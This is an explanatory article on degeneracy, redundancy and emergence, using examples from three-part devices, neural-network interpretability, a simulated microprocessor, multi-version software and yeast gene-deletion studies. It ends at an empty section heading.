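# Degeneracy and emergence in complex systems: why interchangeable parts can defeat one-step models

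## What degeneracy, levels and emergence mean

In biology and the study of complex systems, degeneracy is the capacity of structurally different parts to do the same job. Emergence is a looser term for when a whole shows behaviour or regularities that its parts lack, or that nobody can easily derive from them. The two topics are related because both cause problems for a natural way of studying a complicated thing, which is to take it apart, measure each part and add up the results. This method can fail in two opposite ways, even for a device with only three parts.

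### Two devices with three parts

One device works if any of its three parts works, like a room with three lamps where any one gives enough light to read by. Another works only if all three parts work, like a chain with three links. The effect of a removal is 0 if the device keeps working and 1 if it stops.

| | Any part is enough | Every part is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one part | 0 | 1 |
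| Effect of removing two parts | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of removing all three | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the three single effects | 0 | 3 |
| Joint effect minus that sum | 1 | −2 |

An ablation removes or neutralises a part to see what changes (geneticists call it a deletion or a knockout). Someone who did only single ablations would conclude that no part of the first device matters, although the device consists only of those three parts. They would conclude that each part of the second device carries the entire function, which makes the effects sum to 3 when the total function is only 1.

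The last row of the table shows the interaction. If E(S) is the effect of removing a set S of parts together, and we expect effects to add, the interaction is E(S) minus the sum of the effects of removing each part in S alone. In the first device, removing any two parts still has effect 0, so the pairwise interactions are also 0, and the interaction appears only when all three parts are removed. In a third device, output drops by a third with each part lost. The single effects sum to exactly 1, every interaction is zero, and a list of parts with their separate effects is a complete account.

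A one-step model predicts a whole system's behaviour directly from separately measured parts, with no level in between. Adding up single ablations is the simplest example. It fails here, but either device can still be fully understood by testing all eight combinations of working and broken that three parts allow. The number of combinations doubles with every added part, however, so a system of 100 parts has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ of them.

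The result also depends on whether the test removes parts or repairs them. If all three parts are broken, repairing any one of them makes the first device work again but not the second. So repairs reveal the parts that removals miss, and vice versa.

### Degeneracy and redundancy

Nothing in the table depends on what the parts are made of. The zeros for the first device would be the same whether its three parts were copies of one another or three different mechanisms. Whitacre and Bender (2010), in *Networked buffering*, use the word *redundancy* only for the first case, in which identical components have identical functions in every context. Degenerate components do the same job in some conditions and different jobs, or none, in others. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* compares a boat that has two engines (redundancy) with one that has sails and oars (degeneracy). The first can still move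 with one engine disabled, and the second can be rowed with its sails down. Telling the two cases apart requires changing the conditions. A dead calm disables the sails but not the oars, whereas a bad batch of fuel stops both engines.

The biologists Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, used the broader definition of degeneracy, in which different structures have the same function or output, and argued that it exists at every level of biology from genes to populations. Whitacre and Bender also require a degenerate part to be versatile, meaning that it has several possible functions and shares only some of them with any given neighbour.

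Because of that extra condition, the part that compensates for an ablation may not need to resemble the part that was removed. Suppose one part can do jobs X and Y, and another can do Y and Z. If too few parts are doing Z, the second part can move from Y to Z and the first from X to Y. Spare capacity for X then covers a shortage in Z, although neither part can do both. Whitacre and Bender tested this idea by simulating genes and proteins, with each protein able to bind two kinds of target. Systems of degenerate proteins survived more combinations of gene losses than systems of redundant ones. This advantage disappeared when only proteins that shared a function with the lost genes could respond. Roughly half of the degenerate systems' robustness had come from longer chains of reassignment, like the one from X to Z. This is only a model, and it assumes that the proteins' contributions simply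 add.

Degeneracy has other technical uses. Parameter degeneracy means that many settings of a neural network's weights compute the same function. In the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's theory of emergence, causal degeneracy means that several causes lead to the same effect. Philosophers have a related thesis, multiple realisability, which says that many different lower-level arrangements can realise the same higher-level state or function.

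### Levels, and when a level has its own law

When measuring parts one at a time fails and there are too many combinations to test, the usual solution is to use an intermediate level of description. A level of description is a choice of variables for describing a system, such as molecules, cells or organs. The economist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of why this often works in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He observed that many complex systems are hierarchies, meaning that they consist of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, whether or not any part has authority over the others.

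Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well but imperfectly, and partitions that insulate poorly divide each room into cubicles, each with a thermometer. At the start, temperatures vary widely between cubicles. A few hours later, each room has settled to a single temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. Once the rooms have settled, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the remaining changes.

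A table of numbers r(i, j) gives the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The rate is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours separated by a room wall, and zero for cubicles with no wall in common. When the table lists the cubicles room by room, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is below some small bound ε. Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. In the short run each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only through aggregates such as their average temperature.

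He also gave a reason to expect such systems in nature, using the example of two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One loses all unfinished work at every interruption, while the other builds stable subassemblies of ten parts. With a 1% chance of interruption per part, the first takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. Simon warned against taking that figure seriously as an estimate for evolution. He also granted that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, so we still have to find out whether a particular brain or network is one.

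Replacing many cubicle readings with one room temperature is an example of coarse-graining, which means substituting a few broad states for many detailed ones and usually loses information. Carroll and Parola (2024) point out in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* that this loss generally ruins prediction, which makes a coarse description that still allows prediction special.

Let x be the detailed state, φ the rule that carries it one step forward in time, and π the map from detailed to coarse states. The coarse level has its own law exactly when some rule ψ satisfies π(φ(x)) = ψ(π(x)) for every x. This means that running the system one step and then converting to the coarse state gives the same result as converting first and then applying the coarse rule. The next coarse state then depends only on the present one. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (Atay, Banisch and colleagues, 2016)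 takes this condition as the formal definition of a level, and Carroll and Parola build their classification of emergence on it. For systems that evolve by chance, the condition is called lumpability. It requires that, for any two different coarse states A and B, every detailed state in A has the same probability of moving to B.

Suppose that each working part in the two devices has a 10% chance of failing on any day, independently of the others, that nobody repairs anything, and that we describe each device only as "running" or "stopped". For the device that needs every part, this description has its own law. If the device is running, all three parts must be working, so it stops tomorrow with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%, whatever its past. The device that needs only one part has no such law, because it may have three, two or one working parts left, and its chance of stopping tomorrow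 is then 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Knowing its age would help predict when it will stop, since an old device is more likely to be down to its last part. Atay and colleagues list such apparent memory among the symptoms of a coarse description that does not quite close.

In the second case, it is better to count the working parts, which reduces eight states to four. If the parts are identical copies, the count has its own law, because all three ways of having two working parts give the same odds for what happens next. If one part is replaced with a different design that fails half the time, the count alone no longer determines the odds. Two old parts both survive the day with probability 81%, but an old part and the new one both survive with probability 45%, so the new part has to be tracked separately. Redundancy therefore makes a good coarse description easy to find, while degeneracy can make the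 obvious one fail, though others may still work.

Exact closure is a strict condition for a real system, so Atay and colleagues also measure the difference between the results of blur-then-run and run-then-blur, and call a level approximately closed when that difference is small. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) relaxes the condition differently, by including the coarse level's history. A level then counts as emergent if the detailed past adds nothing to predictions made from the coarse past. Researchers have built numerical measures of emergence on such ideas.

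### Three senses of emergence

In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau separates three meanings of "emergence". The broadest is nominal emergence, in which the whole has a kind of property that its parts cannot have. For example, a cup of water is fluid and transparent although a single water molecule is neither, and a circle has a shape although its points do not. This sense is too broad because it covers nearly everything, including cases with nothing to explain. The circle is one such case, since anyone who knows that all its points lie at the same distance from a centre can derive its shape at once.

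In weak emergence, the behaviour of the whole still follows from the parts and their interactions, but only in a complicated way. In Bedau's preferred version, it can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. In strong emergence, the whole has causal powers of its own that cannot be derived from any account of the parts, even in principle. Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in current science. Carroll and Parola argue that if consciousness were strongly emergent, physicists' well-tested predictions for electrons would have to be wrong for the electrons inside brains. They grant that this is conceivable, but so far nobody has said what the correct theory would look like.

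Degeneracy alone does not imply strong emergence. The device that runs on any one part is a counterexample, because its behaviour follows from one short rule about its parts even though single ablations reveal nothing about it. By Bedau's standard, it is not even weakly emergent. When a one-step model fails, its method of measuring parts and adding up the results has failed, but a better account of the same parts might still succeed.

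*More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972), describes a different obstacle. Anderson fully accepted reductionism, the view that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter. But he rejected the converse, which he called the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who knows those laws can use them to reconstruct the world. His first example was ammonia, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at its tip and three hydrogen atoms at its base. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through to the other side, so the pyramid turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, and the only truly stationary state is an equal mixture of both pyramids. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride inverting at a measurable rate, and for a sugar molecule of some 40 atoms it no longer makes sense to expect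 inversion. The laws are symmetrical throughout, but the symmetry is no longer apparent in larger things. Anderson challenged his readers to predict ammonia's inversion from the fundamental laws without ever using the picture of a pyramid.

His other main example was superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance in some cold materials. Physicists had every law they needed for about 30 years before anyone explained it. Such a delay is evidence of difficulty, but one could object that better computers would shorten it. Anderson would reply that sharp concepts, such as a phase transition or the shape of a nucleus, have exact definitions only in the limit of infinitely many particles, so a computer working upwards from the laws would have to solve an infinite problem and then apply the answer to a finite object. Even so, his examples are cases of weak emergence, since he never doubted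 that the laws fix the outcome. They also have little to do with interchangeable parts. And he thought that analysis, which works downwards from wholes to parts, could be very fruitful, so his essay offers little support for arguments against studying components.

### The same devices inside a neural network

An artificial neural network passes numbers, called activations, through layers of simple units. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights, and a training procedure sets them. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word or word fragment of a text. Some of its parts, called attention heads, copy information from one position in the text to another. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers treat as one meaningful unit, and a circuit is a subset of parts and connections said to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers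 in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations of these internal parts. They test a proposed circuit for faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces what the full model does. They can also ask about identifiability, which is whether the evidence and the accepted criteria single out one explanation or allow several.

The two devices correspond to logic gates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes experiments that run a model on two similar prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and overwrite some activations of one run with those of the other. Overwriting part of a good run with bad activations works like a removal. It finds both inputs of an AND gate, because each is necessary, but neither input of an OR gate, because one is enough. Overwriting part of a bad run with good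 activations works like a repair, and finds the inputs of the OR gate but misses those of the AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda think of backup heads, attention heads that take up a task when researchers disrupt the heads that normally do it, as OR gates. The general name for this is self-repair, in which the contributions of other parts change after an ablation so that the behaviour partly survives.

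Automated searches for circuits have the same blind spot because, according to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), most of them rely on removal tests. An appendix to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives a minimal example. Its toy model has one layer and two attention heads, which output x and y. The model computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When both heads output 1, the result is 1, and it stays 1 if either head is set to zero. None of the three search methods tested recovered both heads.

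## A microprocessor and other engineered systems: usually one part per function

Designers usually give each part of a machine its own function. Chen and Crilly (2016), in *From Modularity to Emergence*, set three conditions for calling a group of elements a module: it can be treated as a single unit, it has one function, and it interacts with everything else through a well-defined interface. In a table lamp, one of their examples, the owner can change the bulb without knowing anything about the wiring in the base, as long as the new bulb has the right fitting and wattage.

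This arrangement makes a machine easier to build and repair. Separate teams can build the parts at the same time from written specifications and test each one before assembly. When the finished machine fails, a technician can trace the missing function to the faulty part and replace it. If parts had overlapping jobs, a machine could pass its tests with a broken part inside it. Spare capacity also costs money. Whitacre, Rohlfshagen and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionary Mechanics*, observe that engineers routinely eliminate the conditions that can lead to degeneracy. They add that many large systems have grown out of the decisions of many people and do not divide neatly, and that nobody can write a specification for unforeseen conditions.

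If removing parts one at a time works anywhere, it should work on a machine with one job per part.

### The radio and its wiring diagram

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) imagined his colleagues trying to repair a transistor radio, knowing only that it should play music. In his story, they buy many identical working radios, sort the hundred or so components into families by shape and colour, and remove components one at a time. Someone finds a wire whose loss stops the music. It leads to a long extendable object, evidently the aerial, which the discoverers name the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then finds a graphite object that the radio also needs, and shows that the radio can play without the aerial. Some apparently identical radios need the aerial and others need the graphite object, and the two laboratories argue until somebody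 notices a switch that determines which one is in use.

Both laboratories removed parts correctly, but with the switch in different positions. Their results conflicted because removing a part shows what it contributes under the conditions of the test, and neither laboratory knew that the conditions differed.

Suppose the biologists finish the job and record the effect of removing every component. Their catalogue would be enough to fix a radio with a burnt-out part, since the part is black instead of red and smells of burnt paint. It would not help if several adjustable components were out of tune, because then nothing is missing and nothing looks wrong. An engineer could still repair that radio with a circuit diagram. The diagram records how the components connect and the value of each, such as the capacity of a capacitor, so the engineer can calculate how the circuit should behave and compare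 that with how it does behave. It also makes familiar groups of components recognisable, such as an amplifier, even in a radio the engineer has never seen. Biologists' diagrams, by contrast, tended to put a favourite protein in the middle and join it to everything else with two-way arrows. Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a formal, quantitative language like the engineers' one. (He had lost the diagram of his own radio, which he gave as part of the reason it was still broken.)

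The essay is a satire and contains no experiment. It also does not show how much of the engineer's advantage comes from the diagram and how much from already knowing what an amplifier is.

### Removing transistors from a simulated chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) started with a complete wiring diagram of the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari video game system. Another team had dissolved the packaging of several chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out the connections of the processor's 3,510 switching transistors. The diagram was accurate enough to simulate the chip and run its old games, and researchers could inspect the state of every transistor in the simulation.

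Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal with three behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Each "behaviour" was ten simulated seconds of the game starting up, because the simulator was too slow for anyone to play and had no joystick. In the removal experiment, they took one transistor at a time and forced its input high, which left it permanently switched on. They counted a game as lost if the system then failed to draw the game's first frame.

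| Games lost when one transistor was stuck on | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the stated number of transistors, but the discrepancy is too small to matter.

The 1,560 transistors in the last row are like the links of the three-link chain because disabling any one of them stops every game. Disabling any one of the 1,565 in the first row could be harmless for several reasons. Some may normally be on at the moments that matter, some may do work that no game needs before its first frame, and a few may have a backup. Disabling one transistor at a time, in one way, is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

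### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

None of the 186 transistors in the second row is specific to a game, even if disabling one stops Donkey Kong and leaves Space Invaders and Pitfall running. This row is the easiest to misread, because it seems natural to call such a transistor a transistor for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording, who knew how the chip works, made this inference in order to reject it. A processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes its internal state or exchanges data with the outside. Its transistors form logic gates, the gates form small circuits such as adders, and every program uses the same circuits. Games differ because their lists of instructions in memory differ.

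A game-specific effect could still arise if Donkey Kong happened to add two numbers with a carry into the eighth binary digit before drawing its first frame, and the other games did so only later. Disabling a transistor in that part of the adder would then stop only Donkey Kong. This result would depend on which additions the three programs perform in their first moments. If the experiment had included a fourth game, some of the 186 transistors would probably have affected two games, and some of the 1,565 harmless ones might have appeared specific to the fourth.

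Jonas and Kording thought the removals would have been more informative if they could have isolated one function, for example by making the processor repeat the same arithmetic operation at every step. "One part per function" is therefore true of the chip only at the right level and for the right functions. Its designers assigned addition to an adder, but they did not assign Donkey Kong to any part.

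This makes the chip a useful control for the biological cases. When removing single parts gives a misleading picture of an organism, degeneracy is an obvious possible explanation, because other parts may have compensated for the missing one. Degeneracy cannot explain the 186, since disabling them had an effect and the chip cannot reorganise itself after damage. The false conclusion came from linking the smallest parts directly to the largest behaviours and leaving out the registers, adders and gates in between.

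Other standard methods of neuroscience did little better:

- A clustering of transistors by their connections, in one region of the chip, found several "types", although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
- Some transistors switched at rates closely related to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as a neuron in the visual system might. None of the five that Jonas and Kording displayed had any direct role in setting that brightness.
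- Pairs of transistors were nearly uncorrelated, which suggests that they act independently. A model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how often many of a set of 64 would switch together.
- Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but they were by-products of the computation.
- Granger causality, which tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another, correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator (a store for intermediate results). For Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction.
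- A method that compresses all the activity into six components recovered the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Both are real, but knowing about them does not explain how the chip processes information.

A perfect wiring diagram made the simulation possible but did not make the chip understandable. Engineers read such a diagram already knowing what registers and adders are, and Jonas and Kording conceded that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained any. This qualifies Lazebnik's argument, since the engineers' language helps largely because it comes with a set of known modules.

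A neuroscientist's blog post, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, argues that the chip is an unfair stand-in for a brain. According to the post, engineers deliberately hide each layer of a computer from the next, so that a game designer doesn't have to think about transistors, and this separation defeats the neuroscientist's tools. Development and learning, by contrast, adjust a brain as a whole, which may tie its parts more closely to what the animal sees and does. The post also cites successes in neuroscience that had no counterpart in the chip, such as erasing particular memories in animals. The argument is informal, but the difference it identifies is real, and Jonas and Kording also advised caution about generalising from processors to brains. Their experiment still shows that these methods can produce orderly, publishable-looking results without revealing how a system works.

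### Three copies and a vote

Engineers sometimes deliberately give several parts the same job, especially where failure would have serious consequences. In triple modular redundancy, three copies of a module receive the same input, and a voter passes on the output that at least two of them produce. Removing any one module has no effect, but removing any two stops the machine, so each pair has an interaction of 1.

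Suppose that each module fails with probability p, independently of the others, and that the voter never fails. The machine fails if two modules fail or if all three do. There are three ways to choose the survivor when exactly two fail, so that case has probability 3p²(1 − p). All three fail with probability p³. Adding the two gives

3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.01 this is 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, or about one failure in 3,400 uses instead of one in 100. Voting helps only if p is below 0.5. At p = 0.5 the formula also gives 0.5, and at higher p voting makes failure more likely.

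Independence between the modules matters even more. Suppose a tenth of each module's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three at once, such as a power cut. Each module still fails 1% of the time, but the machine now fails about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as it would if all failures were independent. Most of those failures come from the shared cause, and better voting cannot prevent them. An aircraft with a triply redundant system once crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts.

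Hardware parts that wear out can often reasonably be assumed to fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this does not hold for software, whose faults are design mistakes. Three copies of one program contain the same mistakes and fail on the same inputs. The proposed remedy was N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs from one specification and the machine selects a result by voting on their outputs. This is degeneracy by design, in the broad sense of the term, and is meant to keep the programs from failing under the same conditions. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used a two-program variant to control its slats and flaps, which disconnected the system if the programs disagreed by more than a set amount.

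### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that hope in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read radar reflections, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clear of ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and, for each input, compared each program's 241 output values with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

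The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. Given their individual failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Programs written at different universities also failed together. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine 936 times, and they failed together on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected by chance.

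Some of the shared mistakes were subtle errors of geometry. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can compute the angle at one of them and check whether it is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot to check for 180. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, because they used the check in different algorithms. Whenever the second failed, so did the first. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reported that many other coincident failures came from seemingly unrelated faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs. Those failures had the input in common rather than the fault, so comparing the programs' code would not have revealed them.

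Voting still helped. The same reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, an improvement of more than fifteenfold. If the programs had failed independently, the formula gives a rate of about 0.0000015 for groups of three. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected the assumption of independence but did not reject the technique. Critics blamed the students' casual methods, but by Knight and Leveson's account none of the critics' own experiments had tested for independence, and a NASA study of 20 other programs also found that failures were not independent. Knight and Leveson's result comes from one small problem, with programs of about 300 to 1,000 lines, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger systems.

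Two studies found the same pattern in programs written by AI systems. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 such programs in three languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against an expected 115, yet voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 short programming problems and found that three-program voting achieved 43% of the gain possible with independent failures. The figure fell below 30% when the same AI model had written all the programs.

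These exceptions make engineering and biology less different. Engineers do build systems whose parts can replace one another, and removing one part at a time from such a system can miss important parts, much as it does in a yeast cell. But engineers choose and document the overlap, so a tester knows which modules to disable together. Engineers' preference for giving each part one job is also a habit, not a requirement. When Whitacre and colleagues simulated the planning of a vehicle fleet, fleets whose vehicles had partly overlapping abilities coped much better with unforeseen changes and were no less efficient, but the overlap made it harder to plan centrally for the whole fleet.

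## Yeast genes: why most single deletions look harmless

Nobody designed the living cell, so there is no list of which parts do the same job, as there would be for an engineered system. Natural selection acts on whether an organism survives and reproduces, regardless of how its parts divide the work. In 2001, Edelman and Gally argued that natural selection inevitably produces degeneracy and could not work without it. Some of the most thorough evidence on overlap between genes comes from baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, a single-celled fungus with about 6,000 genes. Geneticists have deleted nearly all of them one at a time, and have deleted or weakened most of them in pairs.

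### Why natural selection would produce overlap

Edelman and Gally started from two familiar examples, one of which is the genetic code. Cells build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, whose order they read from a gene three letters at a time. Four letters give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 triplets. Three mean "stop", which leaves 61 for the 20 amino acids. Leucine has six, so a mutation in one letter of a leucine triplet often leaves the protein unchanged.

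The other example is antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise foreign molecules. The body makes an enormous variety of them before it meets any infection, and antibodies with quite different binding sites can recognise the same target. These antibodies may differ in what else they recognise, so they also fit Whitacre and Bender's narrower definition of degeneracy. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* counts 22 phenomena to which Edelman later applied the idea, from the genetic code to human communication.

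The case for calling degeneracy "inevitable" is that mutations and accidental gene duplications keep producing new ways to do old jobs, and selection doesn't remove a second way unless it makes the organism less fit. The case for calling it "necessary" is that selection can only act on living variants. If every gene had a job that nothing else could do, many mutations would kill their carriers, leaving less variety to select from. If other parts can cover a gene's old job, the gene can change and perhaps acquire a new one.

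The second claim is harder to defend. Selection requires inherited differences that affect reproduction, and a mutation that makes one enzyme slightly faster provides one without any overlap between parts. A list of 22 examples is good evidence that degeneracy is common, but evolution might still work without it, only more slowly.

### Deleting one gene at a time

*Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* recounts that in 2002 a consortium of laboratories released a collection of yeast strains that each lacked one gene. Most of the deletions made no obvious difference. According to *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models*, yeast can survive the individual loss of more than 80% of its genes. By comparison, about 45% of the transistors in the simulated microprocessor seemed harmless when Jonas and Kording disabled them one at a time.

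Four-fifths of yeast genes can be deleted one at a time without obvious harm, but this does not show that they all have backups. The usual laboratory test grows yeast in a warm, rich broth containing sugar and ready-made amino acids, so the cells have little need for the genes that make amino acids. Deleting one of those genes is harmless there, just as removing a car's headlights is harmless at noon. Some other deletions may do damage too small to notice in a short experiment.

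In *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast*, Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008) therefore varied the conditions, running 1,144 growth tests on the deletion strains under chemical or environmental stress. Each strain carries its own DNA "barcode", so researchers can grow thousands of strains together and then measure which ones have become rarer. *Utilizing yeast chemogenomic profiles for the prediction of pharmacogenomic associations in humans* describes two versions of the test, which rely on yeast's ability to live with two copies of every gene. In one version the strain lacks one copy of a gene, and in the other it lacks both, which is possible only for genes that the cell can survive without.

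With all these conditions, 97% of the deletions had a measurable effect on growth in at least one of them. The exact percentage depends on the threshold for an effect, and with so many tests per strain, a few effects will be false alarms. Even so, far more deletions affected growth than in the broth alone. Nearly every gene affects growth, but often not in the conditions biologists tested first. Hillenmeyer, Ericson and colleagues later used such data to work out what unfamiliar genes do (*Systematic analysis of genome-wide fitness data in yeast reveals novel gene function*, 2010).

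This result still leaves room for backups, because a chemical can reveal a gene's importance in two ways. It can create a need for the gene, for example if the gene's product pumps a poison out of the cell. It can also disable another pathway that had been compensating for the deleted gene. *Chemical-genetic profile analysis of five inhibitory compounds in yeast* calls this second case a "double hit", with the deletion as one hit and the drug as the other. The growth measurements look the same in both cases, so deleting two genes is a better way to find out which genes compensate for which.

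### Calculating a genetic interaction

Geneticists who compare single and double deletions need a rule for what to expect if the two genes have nothing to do with each other. They usually measure fitness as growth relative to an unmodified strain, so that 1 is normal growth and 0 is death, and they expect fitness values to multiply. If deleting gene a reduces growth to 90% of normal and deleting gene b reduces it to 80%, the double mutant should grow at 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of normal. The genetic interaction is the difference between the observed and expected values:

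ε = f(ab) − f(a) × f(b).

Here f(a) and f(b) are the fitness values of the single mutants, and f(ab) is the fitness of the double mutant. The following numbers are invented to illustrate four typical cases.

| Relation between the genes | f(a) | f(b) | Expected f(ab) | Observed f(ab) | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Each partly covers for the other | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.40 | −0.32 |
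| Each fully covers for the other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both belong to one pathway, which either deletion breaks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 | +0.16 |

Geneticists call the third case synthetic lethality, the biological version of a room with two lamps. The sign of ε is opposite to that in the tables of working and broken devices because ε measures surviving fitness, while those tables measured damage. Brain injury researchers call the same pattern a superadditive effect of lesions, and *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) attributes it to degeneracy.

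Whether two genes count as interacting can depend on the rule used to predict the double mutant's fitness. Suppose each single deletion halves fitness and the double mutant grows at a quarter of the normal rate. Under the multiplication rule, which is a sensible convention, the expected fitness is exactly 0.25, so ε is zero. If we added the losses instead, we would expect two losses of 0.5 to kill the cell, so its survival would count as a positive interaction.

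Growth is also only one measure of a deletion's effect. One group of researchers measured the activity of many genes in yeast strains lacking certain signalling enzymes, singly and in combination. *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions* reports that the most common pattern in their data was "mixed epistasis", in which different sets of genes responded differently to the same double deletion. A pair of genes can therefore compensate for each other's loss in some respects but not others, which a single value of ε cannot express.

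### Twenty-three million double mutants

Six thousand genes form about 18 million pairs. In 2016, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues reported on most of them in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*. They used automation to cross yeast strains and measured the growth of about 23 million double mutants, covering 5,416 genes. (There were more mutants than pairs because they tested some pairs more than once or with different mutations.) A cell cannot survive without an essential gene, so for 868 essential genes they used mutations that make the gene's product sensitive to heat. They grew these cells at a temperature where the product still worked, but poorly.

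They found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones. The average gene had a negative interaction with about 2% of the genes tested and a positive one with about 1%. For many of their analyses, they counted an interaction only if it was statistically significant and ε was above 0.08 or below −0.08.

Most pairs of genes, then, behave as the multiplication rule predicts, but the exceptions greatly affect how to interpret the single-deletion results. About 1,000 genes are essential on their own in standard conditions. Among the rest, Costanzo and colleagues found about 10,000 synthetic lethal pairs, involving roughly 3,300 genes. Each of these genes becomes essential when a particular partner is missing, in the same conditions where deleting it alone had looked harmless.

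Negative interactions can also occur between genes that do not back each other up. Proteins often assemble into a larger machine called a protein complex, and Costanzo and colleagues found negative interactions in 63% of the pairs of genes that contribute to the same essential complex. The mutations had only weakened these genes, and a machine with two weakened parts works worse than one with a single weakened part. For genes that the cell can do without, the mutations were complete deletions, and complexes made mostly of such genes tended towards positive interactions. Twenty of 97 had an excess of positive interactions among their members, and only five had an excess of negative ones. Once one missing part has stopped the machine, removing another makes little difference, as in the last row of the table above.

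Positive interactions can also arise less directly. At least three-quarters of these interactions linked genes whose products appear to work in different compartments of the cell. A mutation can, for example, slow the cycle of cell division, which gives the cell time to make up for a second defect that would otherwise have slowed it. A mutation that weakens the proteasome, a complex that destroys faulty proteins, may also let a defective but still useful protein survive longer. Costanzo and colleagues estimated that such protein rescues account for about 30% of the proteasome's positive interactions.

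A gene's whole list of interactions is less ambiguous than any single one, because genes that work together tend to interact with the same partners. Costanzo and colleagues grouped genes by how strongly their lists correlated. Genes with correlations above 0.4 mostly formed clusters that matched known protein complexes and pathways. At correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, those clusters merged into larger groups that shared a process, such as DNA repair, and at lower correlations they merged again into groups that matched cell compartments, such as the nucleus. Growth measurements alone were enough to recover several levels of description that biologists had established by other means, much as Simon's account of nested subsystems would lead one to expect.

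They also used the lists to predict what unfamiliar genes do. An essential gene then known only as YJR141W interacted with other genes in much the same way as genes that cut and finish messenger RNA, the working copies of genes from which cells make proteins. Experiments confirmed that yeast with mutations in this gene finish their messenger RNA badly, and the researchers renamed the gene IPA1. Removing parts can therefore reveal a lot about a system with many backups, as long as researchers remove them in combination and have a way to analyse the results together.

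Even when genes were tested in pairs, about 1,000 showed few interactions of any kind, perhaps because they matter in other conditions or have more than one backup. If three genes can each do the same job, like the lamps in the three-lamp room, only deleting all three reveals what they do. Costanzo and colleagues expected this problem particularly with duplicated genes. Yeast has about 36 billion possible gene triples, roughly 2,000 times the number of pairs.

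### Duplicate genes and alternative pathways

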